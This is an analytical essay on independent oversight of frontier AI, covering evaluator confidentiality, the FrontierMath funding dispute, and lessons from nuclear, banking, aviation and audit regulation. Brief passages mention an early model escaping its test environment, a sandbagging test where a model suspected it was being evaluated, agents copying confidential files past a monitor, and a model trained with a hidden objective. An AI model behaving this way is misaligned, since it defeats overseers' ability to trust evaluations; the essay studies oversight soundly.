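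The rule on unreleased models matters most when a test goes badly. If the non-profit finds that an early version of the model broke out of its test environment, the developer may rightly retrain it before release. The early version then never becomes public, so the evaluator needs special permission to describe what happened, and readers may never learn how close the developer came to releasing it. The same applies to a model that the company only uses internally. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but the developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

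Redactions can also mislead readers even when every remaining sentence is true. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. If a developer had removed the passage about the reasoning as confidential, the report would have sounded much more reassuring than the evidence justified.

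OpenAI includes this example in its May 2026 playbook, which asks evaluators to report the exact system they tested, the budget, the method and their checks for misleading results. Following these requests would make a selective summary easier to spot. However, the playbook allows exceptions for "security or confidentiality concerns" and does not discuss non-disclosure agreements or who has the right to publish.

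On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's freedom to publish therefore depends on how narrowly it and Anthropic define "sensitive".

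### Why an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer

After the report comes out, the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Foundations fund the non-profit evaluator because it can test models before release, so losing access could eventually cost it grants as well. The developer can turn the evaluator away without threatening anyone, by saying that the schedule is tight this time or that another evaluator was a better fit, and either reason might be true.

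*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats freedom to publish as only part of independence. An evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep doing so as new models appear. The paper counts a foundation's grant as a resource the evaluator controls for as long as the grant lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

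A study of 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access they relied on never achieved more than partial independence. That result follows partly from its definitions, which count an evaluator as less independent if others can cut it off. The sample is also small and drawn from public documents. The study still shows how much roles can differ within a joint project. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and were credited as co-authors, but the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models.

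Legal authority doesn't guarantee access either, and an evaluator without it can expect more difficulty. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company to retrieve data from its own automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time, which delayed later audits.

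### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over confidentiality terms concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and the solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set (questions kept back for independent checks).

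Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch asked before the launch, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model that December. Epoch then named OpenAI as the funder, but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about these terms. The contract only partly explains this, because Epoch had been free to tell them that an AI company was paying.

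OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, far more than any earlier model. Readers reasonably wondered whether OpenAI's access to the answers had helped. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch representative wrote that the company had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and a commenter replied, "Get that agreement in writing." No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, but when o3's score came out, Epoch had not finished the holdout set that would have let it check.

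The holdout set can reveal only large distortions. A model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere between 13% and 37% on a set of 50 through chance alone. The set would therefore reveal that a model had memorised most of the answers, but not that it had gained five percentage points from seeing them.

Afterwards, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It can test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but it still needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. Our World in Data now tells readers of its FrontierMath charts that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that the company's models are among those tested. Epoch continued to take industry money, and OpenAI later commissioned a harder set of problems.

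### Good reasons for secrecy

Some of what evaluators learn should stay private, most obviously trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers could also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

Other findings are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a tester got round a model's safeguards, for example, also shows others how to do it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default. But it makes exceptions for material such as datasets on biological weapons and methods of defeating safeguards, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute.

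Tests also lose value once developers can train on the questions, so evaluators need to withhold some material from them. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, holds back some of its tasks entirely. For other private tests, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so that developers cannot work on particular questions. Very few of FrontierMath's problems were public, but the developer with the most to gain had most of the answers.

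Few of these reasons justify hiding an overall result. A developer can disclose that its model failed a test without revealing the model's size. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce many of the risks of deeper access, for example by having evaluators read documents on site, closing evaluators' accounts automatically, or letting them study a model's internals through an interface that never releases the model.

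Some findings are both dangerous to publish and embarrassing to the company. If a monitoring system misses a third of the attempts by AI agents to copy confidential files, publishing that figure could help an attacker, but customers ought to know it. Software security researchers often handle this problem by reporting a flaw privately, giving the company a fixed period to repair it, commonly 90 days, and then publishing. AI evaluators could do the same, extending the deadline only when a neutral party agrees that the danger remains.

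### Private ratings in the nuclear industry

Confidential evaluation can work very well in the right circumstances. The strongest example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The industry funds it. Teams that include experts from other companies visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (the best) to 5, but INPO does not publish the ratings.

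Ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) matter because the industry's chief executives and insurer see them. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO ranked plants in front of the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues who knew about it. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the ratings when setting premiums. Because outsiders would not read the reports, plant staff could admit mistakes more freely. When a public-interest group sued to obtain INPO reports from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could keep them confidential.

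American reactors became much more reliable, with output rising from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but so might stricter federal regulation, longer experience, and the sale of many plants to specialist operators. INPO's effect is hard to separate from these because there was no comparable industry without it.

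The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's private criticism depended on the regulator for its force. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Several conditions made this system work:

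- **Shared losses.** A serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant, and federal law makes all operators help pay for one. Each company therefore wanted the others to be strict.
- **Little competition.** Most electricity companies were regional monopolies when INPO began, so they could share their methods without losing customers.
- **Full membership.** Every company operating a nuclear plant joined, and none could escape a bad rating by leaving quietly.
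- **A strong regulator.** The NRC had its own inspectors and could close a plant.

Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. A disaster involving one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them, but no law makes developers share the cost of the damage. Developers also compete fiercely for customers and staff, so a company that knew a rival had failed a test might use the information to win business. The White House accord is voluntary, and no US agency has the NRC's combination of resident inspectors and settled authority to shut down an operation. An evaluator that sent secret ratings to a developer's board would therefore copy INPO's confidentiality but lack most of the conditions that made it useful.

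### AEF-1 and standard contracts

Under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025), evaluators should at least be able to ask the model anything and, ideally, examine its internals. They should also have enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results. They should control the scope, methods and presentation of their findings, minimise conflicts of interest and describe their methods openly.

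SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies these conditions. It tells readers which versions of a model it could test and whether its access was good enough, and it discloses any funding. Developers see a draft and can identify confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

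Contract excerpts that OpenAI published require testers to get written approval for any publication. SecureBio has assessed OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5, and published its own reports. It may have negotiated less restrictive terms, or OpenAI may have approved the reports. Outsiders cannot tell which, because its terms are confidential.

AEF-1 also applies only to evaluators that adopt it, and competitors can win work from them by accepting weaker terms. The Forum's members would have more leverage if they collectively refused such terms, but a developer could still turn to a large consulting firm. A standards body or legislature could prevent developers from avoiding the stronger terms this way by requiring them all to use the same basic contract.

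Under such a contract, the evaluator might get at least 20 business days of access and then send the developer a draft report. The developer would have ten days to correct errors and request redactions. It could attach a reply but could not block publication, and the evaluator could publish if the developer missed the deadline. The report would give a reason for each redaction, such as "security" or "trade secret", and explain whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion. The contract would be public.

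Developers could still withhold information before testing starts. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record in advance what they need, and a neutral arbitrator to settle disputes over access. The developer could offer an alternative, as online platforms can under the EU's Digital Services Act when researchers request data. If the evaluator still could not get what it needed, it could report that it did not have enough evidence to reach a conclusion. This rule is valuable because a developer might otherwise turn a likely failure into a pass by hiding the relevant records. It would work best if customers or regulators treated "not enough evidence" as seriously as a failure.

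### Different reports for different readers

Kalkar and colleagues would also give different readers different versions of the findings:

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The developer and the body that licenses evaluators | The full report, including confidential material |
| A regulator or court, when the developer must fix something | The full report, under the same security rules as the evaluator |
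| An arbitrator or review panel | The parts that bear on the dispute |
| A company that uses the model | Findings about its own use, without the developer's trade secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns from many evaluations |
| The public | The scope, overall result and limitations, in a standard format |

Tiers like these let an evaluator describe a dangerous flaw fully to someone who can act on it while telling the public that it exists. With so few frontier developers, though, readers could often guess which company an anonymous "pattern" described. The public statement would also contain less than METR and SecureBio already publish voluntarily, so it should be a minimum, and evaluators should be free to publish anything else that is neither dangerous nor a trade secret.

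### Funding tied to guaranteed access

Even a good contract covers only one evaluation, and the developer can decline to sign the next. To remove that threat, a funder could commit money for several years while developers commit to providing access for the same period. For example, a levy could fund the non-profit evaluator at $6 million a year for five years, and each developer would have to give it access to every new frontier model on the standard terms. A developer could suspend access after a security breach, but only if someone independent confirmed it. The evaluator could then publish a harsh report in the second year without losing access in the third.

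The drawback is that developers could be stuck with a slow or careless evaluator. The fund could replace an evaluator that did poor work, provided that it published its reasons and did not let developers choose the successor. It would also need to decide on renewal without asking developers for their preference, or the evaluator might become more lenient in its fifth year to improve its chances of renewal.

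## Enforcement and appeals

An evaluator with guaranteed access can publish a harsh report, but someone still has to make the developer fix the fault. Enforcement intensity is how hard an oversight body presses for that fix. Its four measurable parts are the number of inspections the body carries out, the number of faults it records per inspection, the penalties it imposes, and the time it takes to act after first finding a fault.

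A low count on any of these can mean either compliance or leniency. Two SROs might each record ten faults a year, even though one oversees developers that have only ten and the other oversees developers that have fifty. Penalties are just as ambiguous, since a body that fines nobody may have deterred every violation. To tell compliance from leniency, a researcher needs two inspectors' judgments of the same company. The back-checks in Gujarat provided such pairs, and American banking has produced thousands of them.

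### Two examiners for the same bank

State-chartered US banks have a state and a federal supervisor. After a 1994 law, the two took turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners at 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the turns followed the calendar, federal examiners did not systematically arrive when a bank was in worse shape.

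Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners. They made 3,665 of the 5,946 downgrades (62%), and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

After a federal examination, banks also reported more bad loans, held slightly more capital and made less profit, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. That would have narrowed the gap in ratings, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than measured.

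Banks were also 40% more likely to fall into severe distress later when state leniency widened the gap between their federal and state ratings by one standard deviation. This link is weaker evidence than the ratings gap itself, because lenient supervisors were not assigned to banks at random. The 2014 journal version of *Inconsistent Regulators* is accordingly more cautious, concluding only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

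Industry money may explain state examiners' leniency, because states charge banks for supervision while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) do not charge for these examinations. Relative to federal examiners, state examiners were about 30% more lenient toward banks one standard deviation larger, and larger banks pay higher fees. But larger banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand. The strongest predictor of leniency that Agarwal and colleagues found was local unemployment, which suggests that state examiners were protecting jobs. Poorly trained and inexperienced examiners were also more lenient. Hopes of a job in banking do not seem to have mattered, since examiners were stricter in states where more of them later moved into finance.

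Another comparison in the paper, which covers all US banks, fits the fee explanation better. It includes two federal agencies that were funded by fees, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks. When Agarwal and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were stricter than state regulators, but the OCC and the OTS were not measurably different from state regulators. Agarwal and colleagues draw no conclusion about the OCC and the OTS, because they have no estimate from the rotation to check those results against.

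*Supranational supervision* found that local bank supervisors in Europe favoured larger institutions and that a central supervisor removed this bias. But the central supervisor also seems to have lost some of the information in banks' risk models, and companies that borrowed mainly from the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales and employment. An AI supervisor far removed from developers might likewise be fairer but less informed.

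### Washington Mutual and Countrywide

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) relied on one company, Washington Mutual, for 12% to 15% of its fee income, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). At the 2008 level of fees, that was roughly $32 million to $40 million a year. Washington Mutual held more than $300 billion in assets and was the largest company the OTS supervised. It failed in September 2008 after years of careless mortgage lending, in the largest bank failure in US history.

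| Measure | Washington Mutual's record | What it might suggest on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Examination hours rose from 17,825 in 2003 to 30,784 in 2006 | Close scrutiny |
| Findings | 148 in 2003 and 45 in 2006 | A bank that was improving |
| Penalties | No formal action over unsafe lending | A sound bank |
| Time to action | More than four and a half years from the 2003 report to the first informal action | A slow regulator |

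Findings fell by 70% while hours rose by 73%, although the two are not strictly comparable because the hours include some technology and consumer-protection work. Many problems had gone uncorrected, so a reader who saw only those two figures could have wrongly concluded that the bank was getting safer. Examiners repeatedly criticised the bank's mortgage checks, yet rated it 2, or "fundamentally sound", every year until 2008. When the inspectors general asked why, examiners replied that the bank was making money and borrowers were still paying.

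In early 2008, the OTS finally asked the bank's board for a resolution to fix the bank's problems, and the bank's own regulatory relations officer drafted it. Two regional OTS officials objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but their director approved it. The next agreement was tougher, but the OTS let the bank remove an outside review of its board and signed the agreement only 18 days before the bank closed.

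The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) treated banks as "constituents". In 2006 the OTS argued against stricter limits on risky mortgages, using Washington Mutual's figures on the business it would lose. This comes close to the definition of capture used earlier, because there was a bad outcome and a visible way for the company to influence that outcome. InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reports that Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, called the fee relationship a "clear conflict of interest".

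But no document shows an official treating the bank leniently to protect the fees it paid. The examiners' explanation, that a profitable bank is hard to downgrade, would also apply at a taxpayer-funded agency. Supervisors that don't depend on fees from the banks they examine have failed too. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, notes that nearly everyone put considerable blame on supervisors after Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic collapsed in 2023. The banks' federal supervisors were the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, neither of which depends on examination fees.

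Countrywide, another large mortgage lender, shows how a company can get a more lenient supervisor by changing its charter. In 2007 it became a savings bank, moving from supervision by the OCC and the Federal Reserve to supervision by the OTS, which Congress abolished in 2011. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, attribute the move to the OCC's closer scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. A regulator that gains and loses companies this way has a reason to be lenient even with those that never threaten to leave.

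The OCC still charges fees, but it now adds a surcharge for banks rated 3, 4 or 5, according to Compliance Alliance's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*. A bad rating therefore brings in money to pay for the extra supervision. An AI body could copy this, though a large surcharge would give the body a reason to report faults that didn't exist. Mandatory membership of a single body would do more to prevent a change of regulator like Countrywide's. The Cato Institute would instead charter several specialised private bodies under different federal agencies, and acknowledges that developers might then choose the most lenient one.

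### Boeing's delegated staff

Boeing's role in its own oversight went further than the banks', because its employees did much of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' staff certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these staff, and they reported to the agency. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

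A company could then keep a dangerous test result from the regulator. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software pushed the nose down, and judged the outcome catastrophic. House investigators later found that several employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. The same software contributed to both fatal crashes. The surveys mentioned earlier suggest that many such employees felt pressure from managers who controlled their careers.

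One advantage of delegation is that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any visiting inspector could. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each delegated employee and made it illegal for Boeing's managers to interfere with their work. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some final safety certificates for new aircraft, with the agency and the company alternating weeks. If the FAA published how many defects each side found, outsiders could compare the two much as Agarwal and colleagues compared bank examiners.

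Thomas proposes something similar for AI. Each developer would designate safety officers, and those who signed off on required evaluations might need a licence from the SRO. The officers would also sit on a joint committee that could warn the SRO's board directly. A licence they could take to another employer would make it easier to refuse a bad order, but it would not protect their unvested shares. Boeing's example suggests that the SRO should also have a say in appointing and dismissing them.

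### Strict rules that hurt smaller rivals

Industry influence can also make rules too strict for some companies. A testing requirement that costs $20 million a year equals 0.1% of the revenue of a developer earning $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. The larger company might support the rule even if it did not improve safety.

Toy testing shows how this can happen without anyone planning it. In 2007 Mattel recalled about two million toys because of lead paint. The recalls helped prompt Congress to pass a law that made manufacturers of children's products pay outside laboratories to test them, which the large toymakers could easily afford. In 2009 Mattel obtained permission to use its own laboratories, provided that it shielded them from company pressure. Small workshops with no laboratories had to keep paying for outside tests until Congress eased the rules for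 small batches in 2011. Children needed protection from lead, and nothing shows that Mattel wanted to hurt the workshops, but Mattel ended up with a cheaper way to comply.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, considers the danger that rules will keep out competitors smaller in AI than in stockbroking. Training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the added cost of compliance would deter few competitors. Potential entrants and their investors could also object during public comment, before a rule took effect.

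The argument about cost is persuasive for a company that spends $2 billion on training, since $20 million is only 1% of that. Delay is a bigger problem, because an established developer can keep selling its current model while the SRO tests the next one, but a newcomer with a single model earns nothing until it passes. Incumbents could also push for a lower membership threshold, to bring in smaller companies that pose little danger. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and would let the government supervisor, rather than the SRO, change the threshold. That seems right, because existing members would otherwise decide who had to join.

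Strict rules can be leniently enforced. Both the European and American studies found that supervisors close to the industry were easier on larger banks. If an AI body did the same, a small developer might face the full written rule while a large one negotiated exceptions. Publishing the four measures of enforcement separately for large and small members would expose this, although with a dozen members the numbers would be small.

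### Whether developers will police one another

Thomas expects competition to keep the SRO strict. A given rule costs some developers more than others, so some company will always benefit when the SRO enforces it against a rival.

Suppose there are six developers, and strict enforcement of a rule would delay one company's model and cost it $60 million in sales. If those customers spread evenly among the other five, each rival gains $12 million. But the same strict interpretation will apply to the rivals later, and a similar delay would cost any of them $60 million. A rival can therefore expect to gain from supporting strict enforcement only if it thinks its own chance of failing under the rule is below 20%. Thomas's claim should hold when developers have different weaknesses, but not when they share one, such as being unable to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has noticed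 a test.

Competitors in other industries have a mixed record of policing one another. The Nasdaq dealers whose collusion led to the 1996 settlement were competitors, and they policed one another only to keep prices high. The nuclear industry's private ratings worked better, but those companies shared the cost of an accident and mostly did not compete for customers. Rivalry may still provide useful information, since a developer that hires a competitor's engineers or tests a competitor's model can notice problems an examiner would miss. But it is a poor substitute for a duty to enforce, and Thomas would also write that duty into the law.

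### From an examination to federal court

Thomas's enforcement route has six stages:

1. **Examination.** The SRO's enforcement staff audit a developer's practices, from its choice of training data to its monitoring after release. A separate technical staff designs the tests.
2. **Settlement.** If the developer contests a finding, the two sides first try to agree on how to fix the problem.
3. **Adjudication.** The few disputes they cannot settle go to a formal hearing.
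4. **The SRO's board.** The losing developer can appeal to the governors.
5. **The supervisor.** The government agency can then review the board's decision.
6. **Federal court.** A judge has the last word.

Most cases would end in settlement, as they do in finance. Settling is sensible when the developer fixes the fault, but the resolution Washington Mutual drafted for itself shows how a company can settle without fixing the problem. The SRO could guard against this by writing the terms itself, setting a deadline for each repair and publishing whether the developer met it.

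The law would also have to specify what happens to the model during an appeal. If the hearing and the three appeals took three months each, a dispute would last a year. If the model stayed on the market, a developer earning $50 million a month from it would make $600 million in that time, so it would have good reason to appeal even with no hope of winning. If the model stayed off the market, an examiner's mistake could cost an innocent developer the same amount. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for review and decide in advance whether a model can stay in use under temporary safeguards. A model that fails a biological-risk test could, for instance, remain available to vetted customers with the dangerous functions switched off.

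### When the SRO does not act

Every stage in that list after the first depends on the SRO recording a fault. Thomas therefore gives the supervisor power to enforce the rules directly against developers, so the SRO knows that the government may take over cases that the SRO ignores. The supervisor could sue to suspend a model and could sanction the SRO for neglecting its duty. Thomas expects the SRO to impose lighter measures, such as extra testing, and the supervisor to save its smaller staff for suspensions and large fines.

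The supervisor could also fill gaps in the rules. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard on a particular subject, but Thomas says the regulator cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can add to or delete an SRO's rules directly. Thomas would combine these powers, so that the AI supervisor could request a rule by a fixed date and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate.

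William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, hoped the government would never have to use such powers. He wanted it to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after failures by exchanges and dealers, Congress expanded the SEC's authority over their rules and disciplinary decisions.

Washington Mutual had a second regulator of this kind, and it did not help. The FDIC insured the bank's deposits and had legal power to examine the bank and act against it. But under an agreement between the agencies, it could review information at the bank only with the OTS's permission, which required showing that the bank was high-risk. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General called this logic circular, because the FDIC needed the information to judge the risk. The OTS limited the number of FDIC staff on site and refused to let them review loan files.

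The FDIC also chose not to use its enforcement power in 2008. The inspectors general blame the procedural steps involved, but a senior FDIC official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the other regulators would have seen using it as an "act of war". An AI supervisor that has to work with the same SRO every week will feel similar pressure. It would need access to developers that does not depend on the SRO's consent. It would also need triggers set in law that require it to act, such as a serious fault that stays open for 90 days, so that stepping in would look less like an attack on a colleague.

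### Who can appeal a lenient finding

Under Thomas's plan, a developer whose model fails evaluation has up to three appeals, but nobody outside the self-regulatory organization (SRO) has an equivalent right to appeal if it passes a dangerous model. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), US courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. FINRA's enforcement staff can appeal when they think a hearing panel was too lenient, but an investor cannot appeal FINRA's decision not to bring a case.

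When only developers appeal, appeals can add unsafe releases but cannot reverse them. Suppose an SRO judges 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, and gets 10% of each group wrong. It blocks ten safe models and passes ten unsafe ones. Every blocked developer appeals, and the panel releases eight of the ten safe models but also nine of the 90 unsafe ones. Only two safe models remain blocked, but the number of unsafe models on the market has risen from ten to 19, even though the panel decided 89 of the 100 appeals correctly.

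Examiners may also become lenient to avoid appeals. A harsh finding can lead to months of hearings and a public reversal, whereas a lenient one usually attracts no attention unless something goes wrong years later. Developers arguably deserve stronger appeal rights, since they stand to lose their product and the law usually gives more protection to whoever faces a penalty. But somebody should also be able to contest a pass when an unsafe model could harm thousands of people who have no part in the case.

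**Third-party complaints** would let customers, researchers or rivals ask the SRO to reopen a decision. Complaints achieve little if the SRO can ignore them. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC for years that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, but the agency did not stop it before Madoff confessed in 2008. A rule could require the SRO to reply in writing within 30 days and let the complainant appeal a refusal to the supervisor. EU competition law handles complaints in roughly this way, and complainants can challenge a formal rejection in court. Developers might file complaints just to delay competitors, so a complaint should not hold up a release unless the supervisor finds that it has merit.

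Published dissents from examiners matter because outsiders will often know too little to complain well. At the OTS, one official objected to loans made without any information about the borrower's income or assets, and the regional official in charge of Washington Mutual's examiners dismissed this person as a "lone ranger". The two officials who criticised the bank's draft resolution had no more success. Automatically sending dissents to the FDIC, the second regulator, would have given it the evidence of risk it needed to demand access. An AI safety examiner's dissent could go to the supervisor in full and to the public without dangerous details. Examiners might dissent less often if colleagues treated it as disloyalty, so the SRO would have to protect their jobs.

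**Whistleblower routes** are for people inside the developer. FINRA created a whistleblower office after the Madoff fraud, and the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A percentage would not suit an AI body whose usual penalty is extra testing, because it would rarely have money to share. A fixed reward would work better, along with a rule that confidentiality agreements cannot prevent reports to the supervisor.

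Finally, Congress could require **the supervisor to review some passes** even when nobody complains. With so few frontier models, a small sample would miss most errors. If the SRO passes 30 models a year and three of those passes are wrong, a random review of three models has a 28% chance of including at least one wrong pass. Reviewing ten raises the chance to 72%. The supervisor could also review every pass that an examiner opposed, and choose the rest at random so that the SRO could not predict them.

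### Private nondelegation

The more power an SRO has to punish, the more likely courts are to object to it. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help regulate an industry, but a government agency must keep ultimate authority over that body. An SRO that could block a model's release with no government review would probably violate this rule.

The leading recent case is *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Membership is practically essential for most brokers, so expulsion could have closed the firm. A federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that FINRA could not expel it without SEC review first, but the court did not stop FINRA from continuing its case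 against the firm.

That ruling was preliminary, and it left open whether the rest of FINRA's structure is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. That month it also told lower courts to reconsider several challenges to the federal horse-racing authority, a newer private regulator, after appeals courts disagreed about its enforcement powers. For now, an AI law would be safest if no suspension or expulsion took effect until the supervisor had reviewed it.

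Some critics think supervision would not be enough. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's officials exercise executive power, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the government to appoint them. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made this argument to a court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If courts accepted the argument, Thomas's plan would be in serious trouble, because it relies on a private board, which the president cannot remove, to keep the SRO independent.

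Adding government review to satisfy the courts would also slow the SRO down, and speed is one of the main reasons to have one. The Cato Institute proposes leaving research, standards and testing to private bodies and reserving penalties and bans for an agency, or at least delaying them until after a prompt agency review. Developers would then get the strictest procedure for the decisions that matter most to them. This would also add to the asymmetry in appeals, because private nondelegation protects companies from a harsh private regulator but does not protect the public from a lenient one. Congress would have to create any review of lenient findings.

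The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would largely avoid this constitutional problem because it would be voluntary and have no government power to misuse. It would instead face antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law review article on AI self-regulation, identifies as the central legal limit on private governance. If three leading developers jointly withheld certification from a smaller competitor, that company could argue that they had organised a boycott. Fair procedures and a right of appeal would help the authority defend itself, but they would again protect developers that fail its tests, and the authority would have little legal reason to let anyone contest a pass.

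## External audit, accreditation and licensing of evaluators

Evaluators also need to be assessed. Six developers are due to hire outside auditors this month under the White House accord, but no federal agency decides which auditors are fit for the work. In other fields, governments accredit evaluators before they start, inspect their finished work, and revoke the licences of those that do poor work.

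An accreditor can find an unqualified team, weak security or an owner with shares in a developer, but can't tell how an evaluator will behave when its largest client wants a favourable report. A written application may not reveal much about skill either. Medical and chemical laboratories therefore also take practical proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and already knows what is in it.

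An AI licensing body could run the same kind of exam with models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. An exam would also need some models with no planted flaw, or an evaluator could pass by reporting a flaw in every model.

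Inspectors who reopen a finished evaluation can find skipped tests and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. They can detect a false reading only by measuring again, and can find very little if the evaluator kept poor records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, "oversight begins too late". The KPMG leak shows why the timing matters, because staff who knew which audits the inspectors had picked went back and improved the paperwork.

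The threat of losing a licence gives evaluators a reason to fear external audit and accreditation, though revoking a licence does not itself detect faults. In the earlier example, reporting a fault cost an evaluator $2.4 million on average and being exposed for hiding it cost $20 million, so reporting was cheaper only if the chance of exposure was above 12%. Suppose inspectors reopen a quarter of all evaluations and notice a hidden fault half the time. A 5% chance of exposure then rises to about 17%, which makes reporting cheaper. But if the largest penalty is a $1 million fine, hiding the fault is cheaper even when exposure is certain.

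### How the PCAOB works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, combines external audit, accreditation and licensing. Congress created it in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB is a private non-profit under the SEC's control.

Listed companies still pay their own auditors, so the basic conflict of interest remains. The PCAOB tries to make leniency riskier by inspecting accounting firms. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, with each listed company's share based on its market value. An auditor may not give a clean opinion to a company whose fee is overdue. The firms that the PCAOB inspects contribute very little, so they can't punish it by withholding money.

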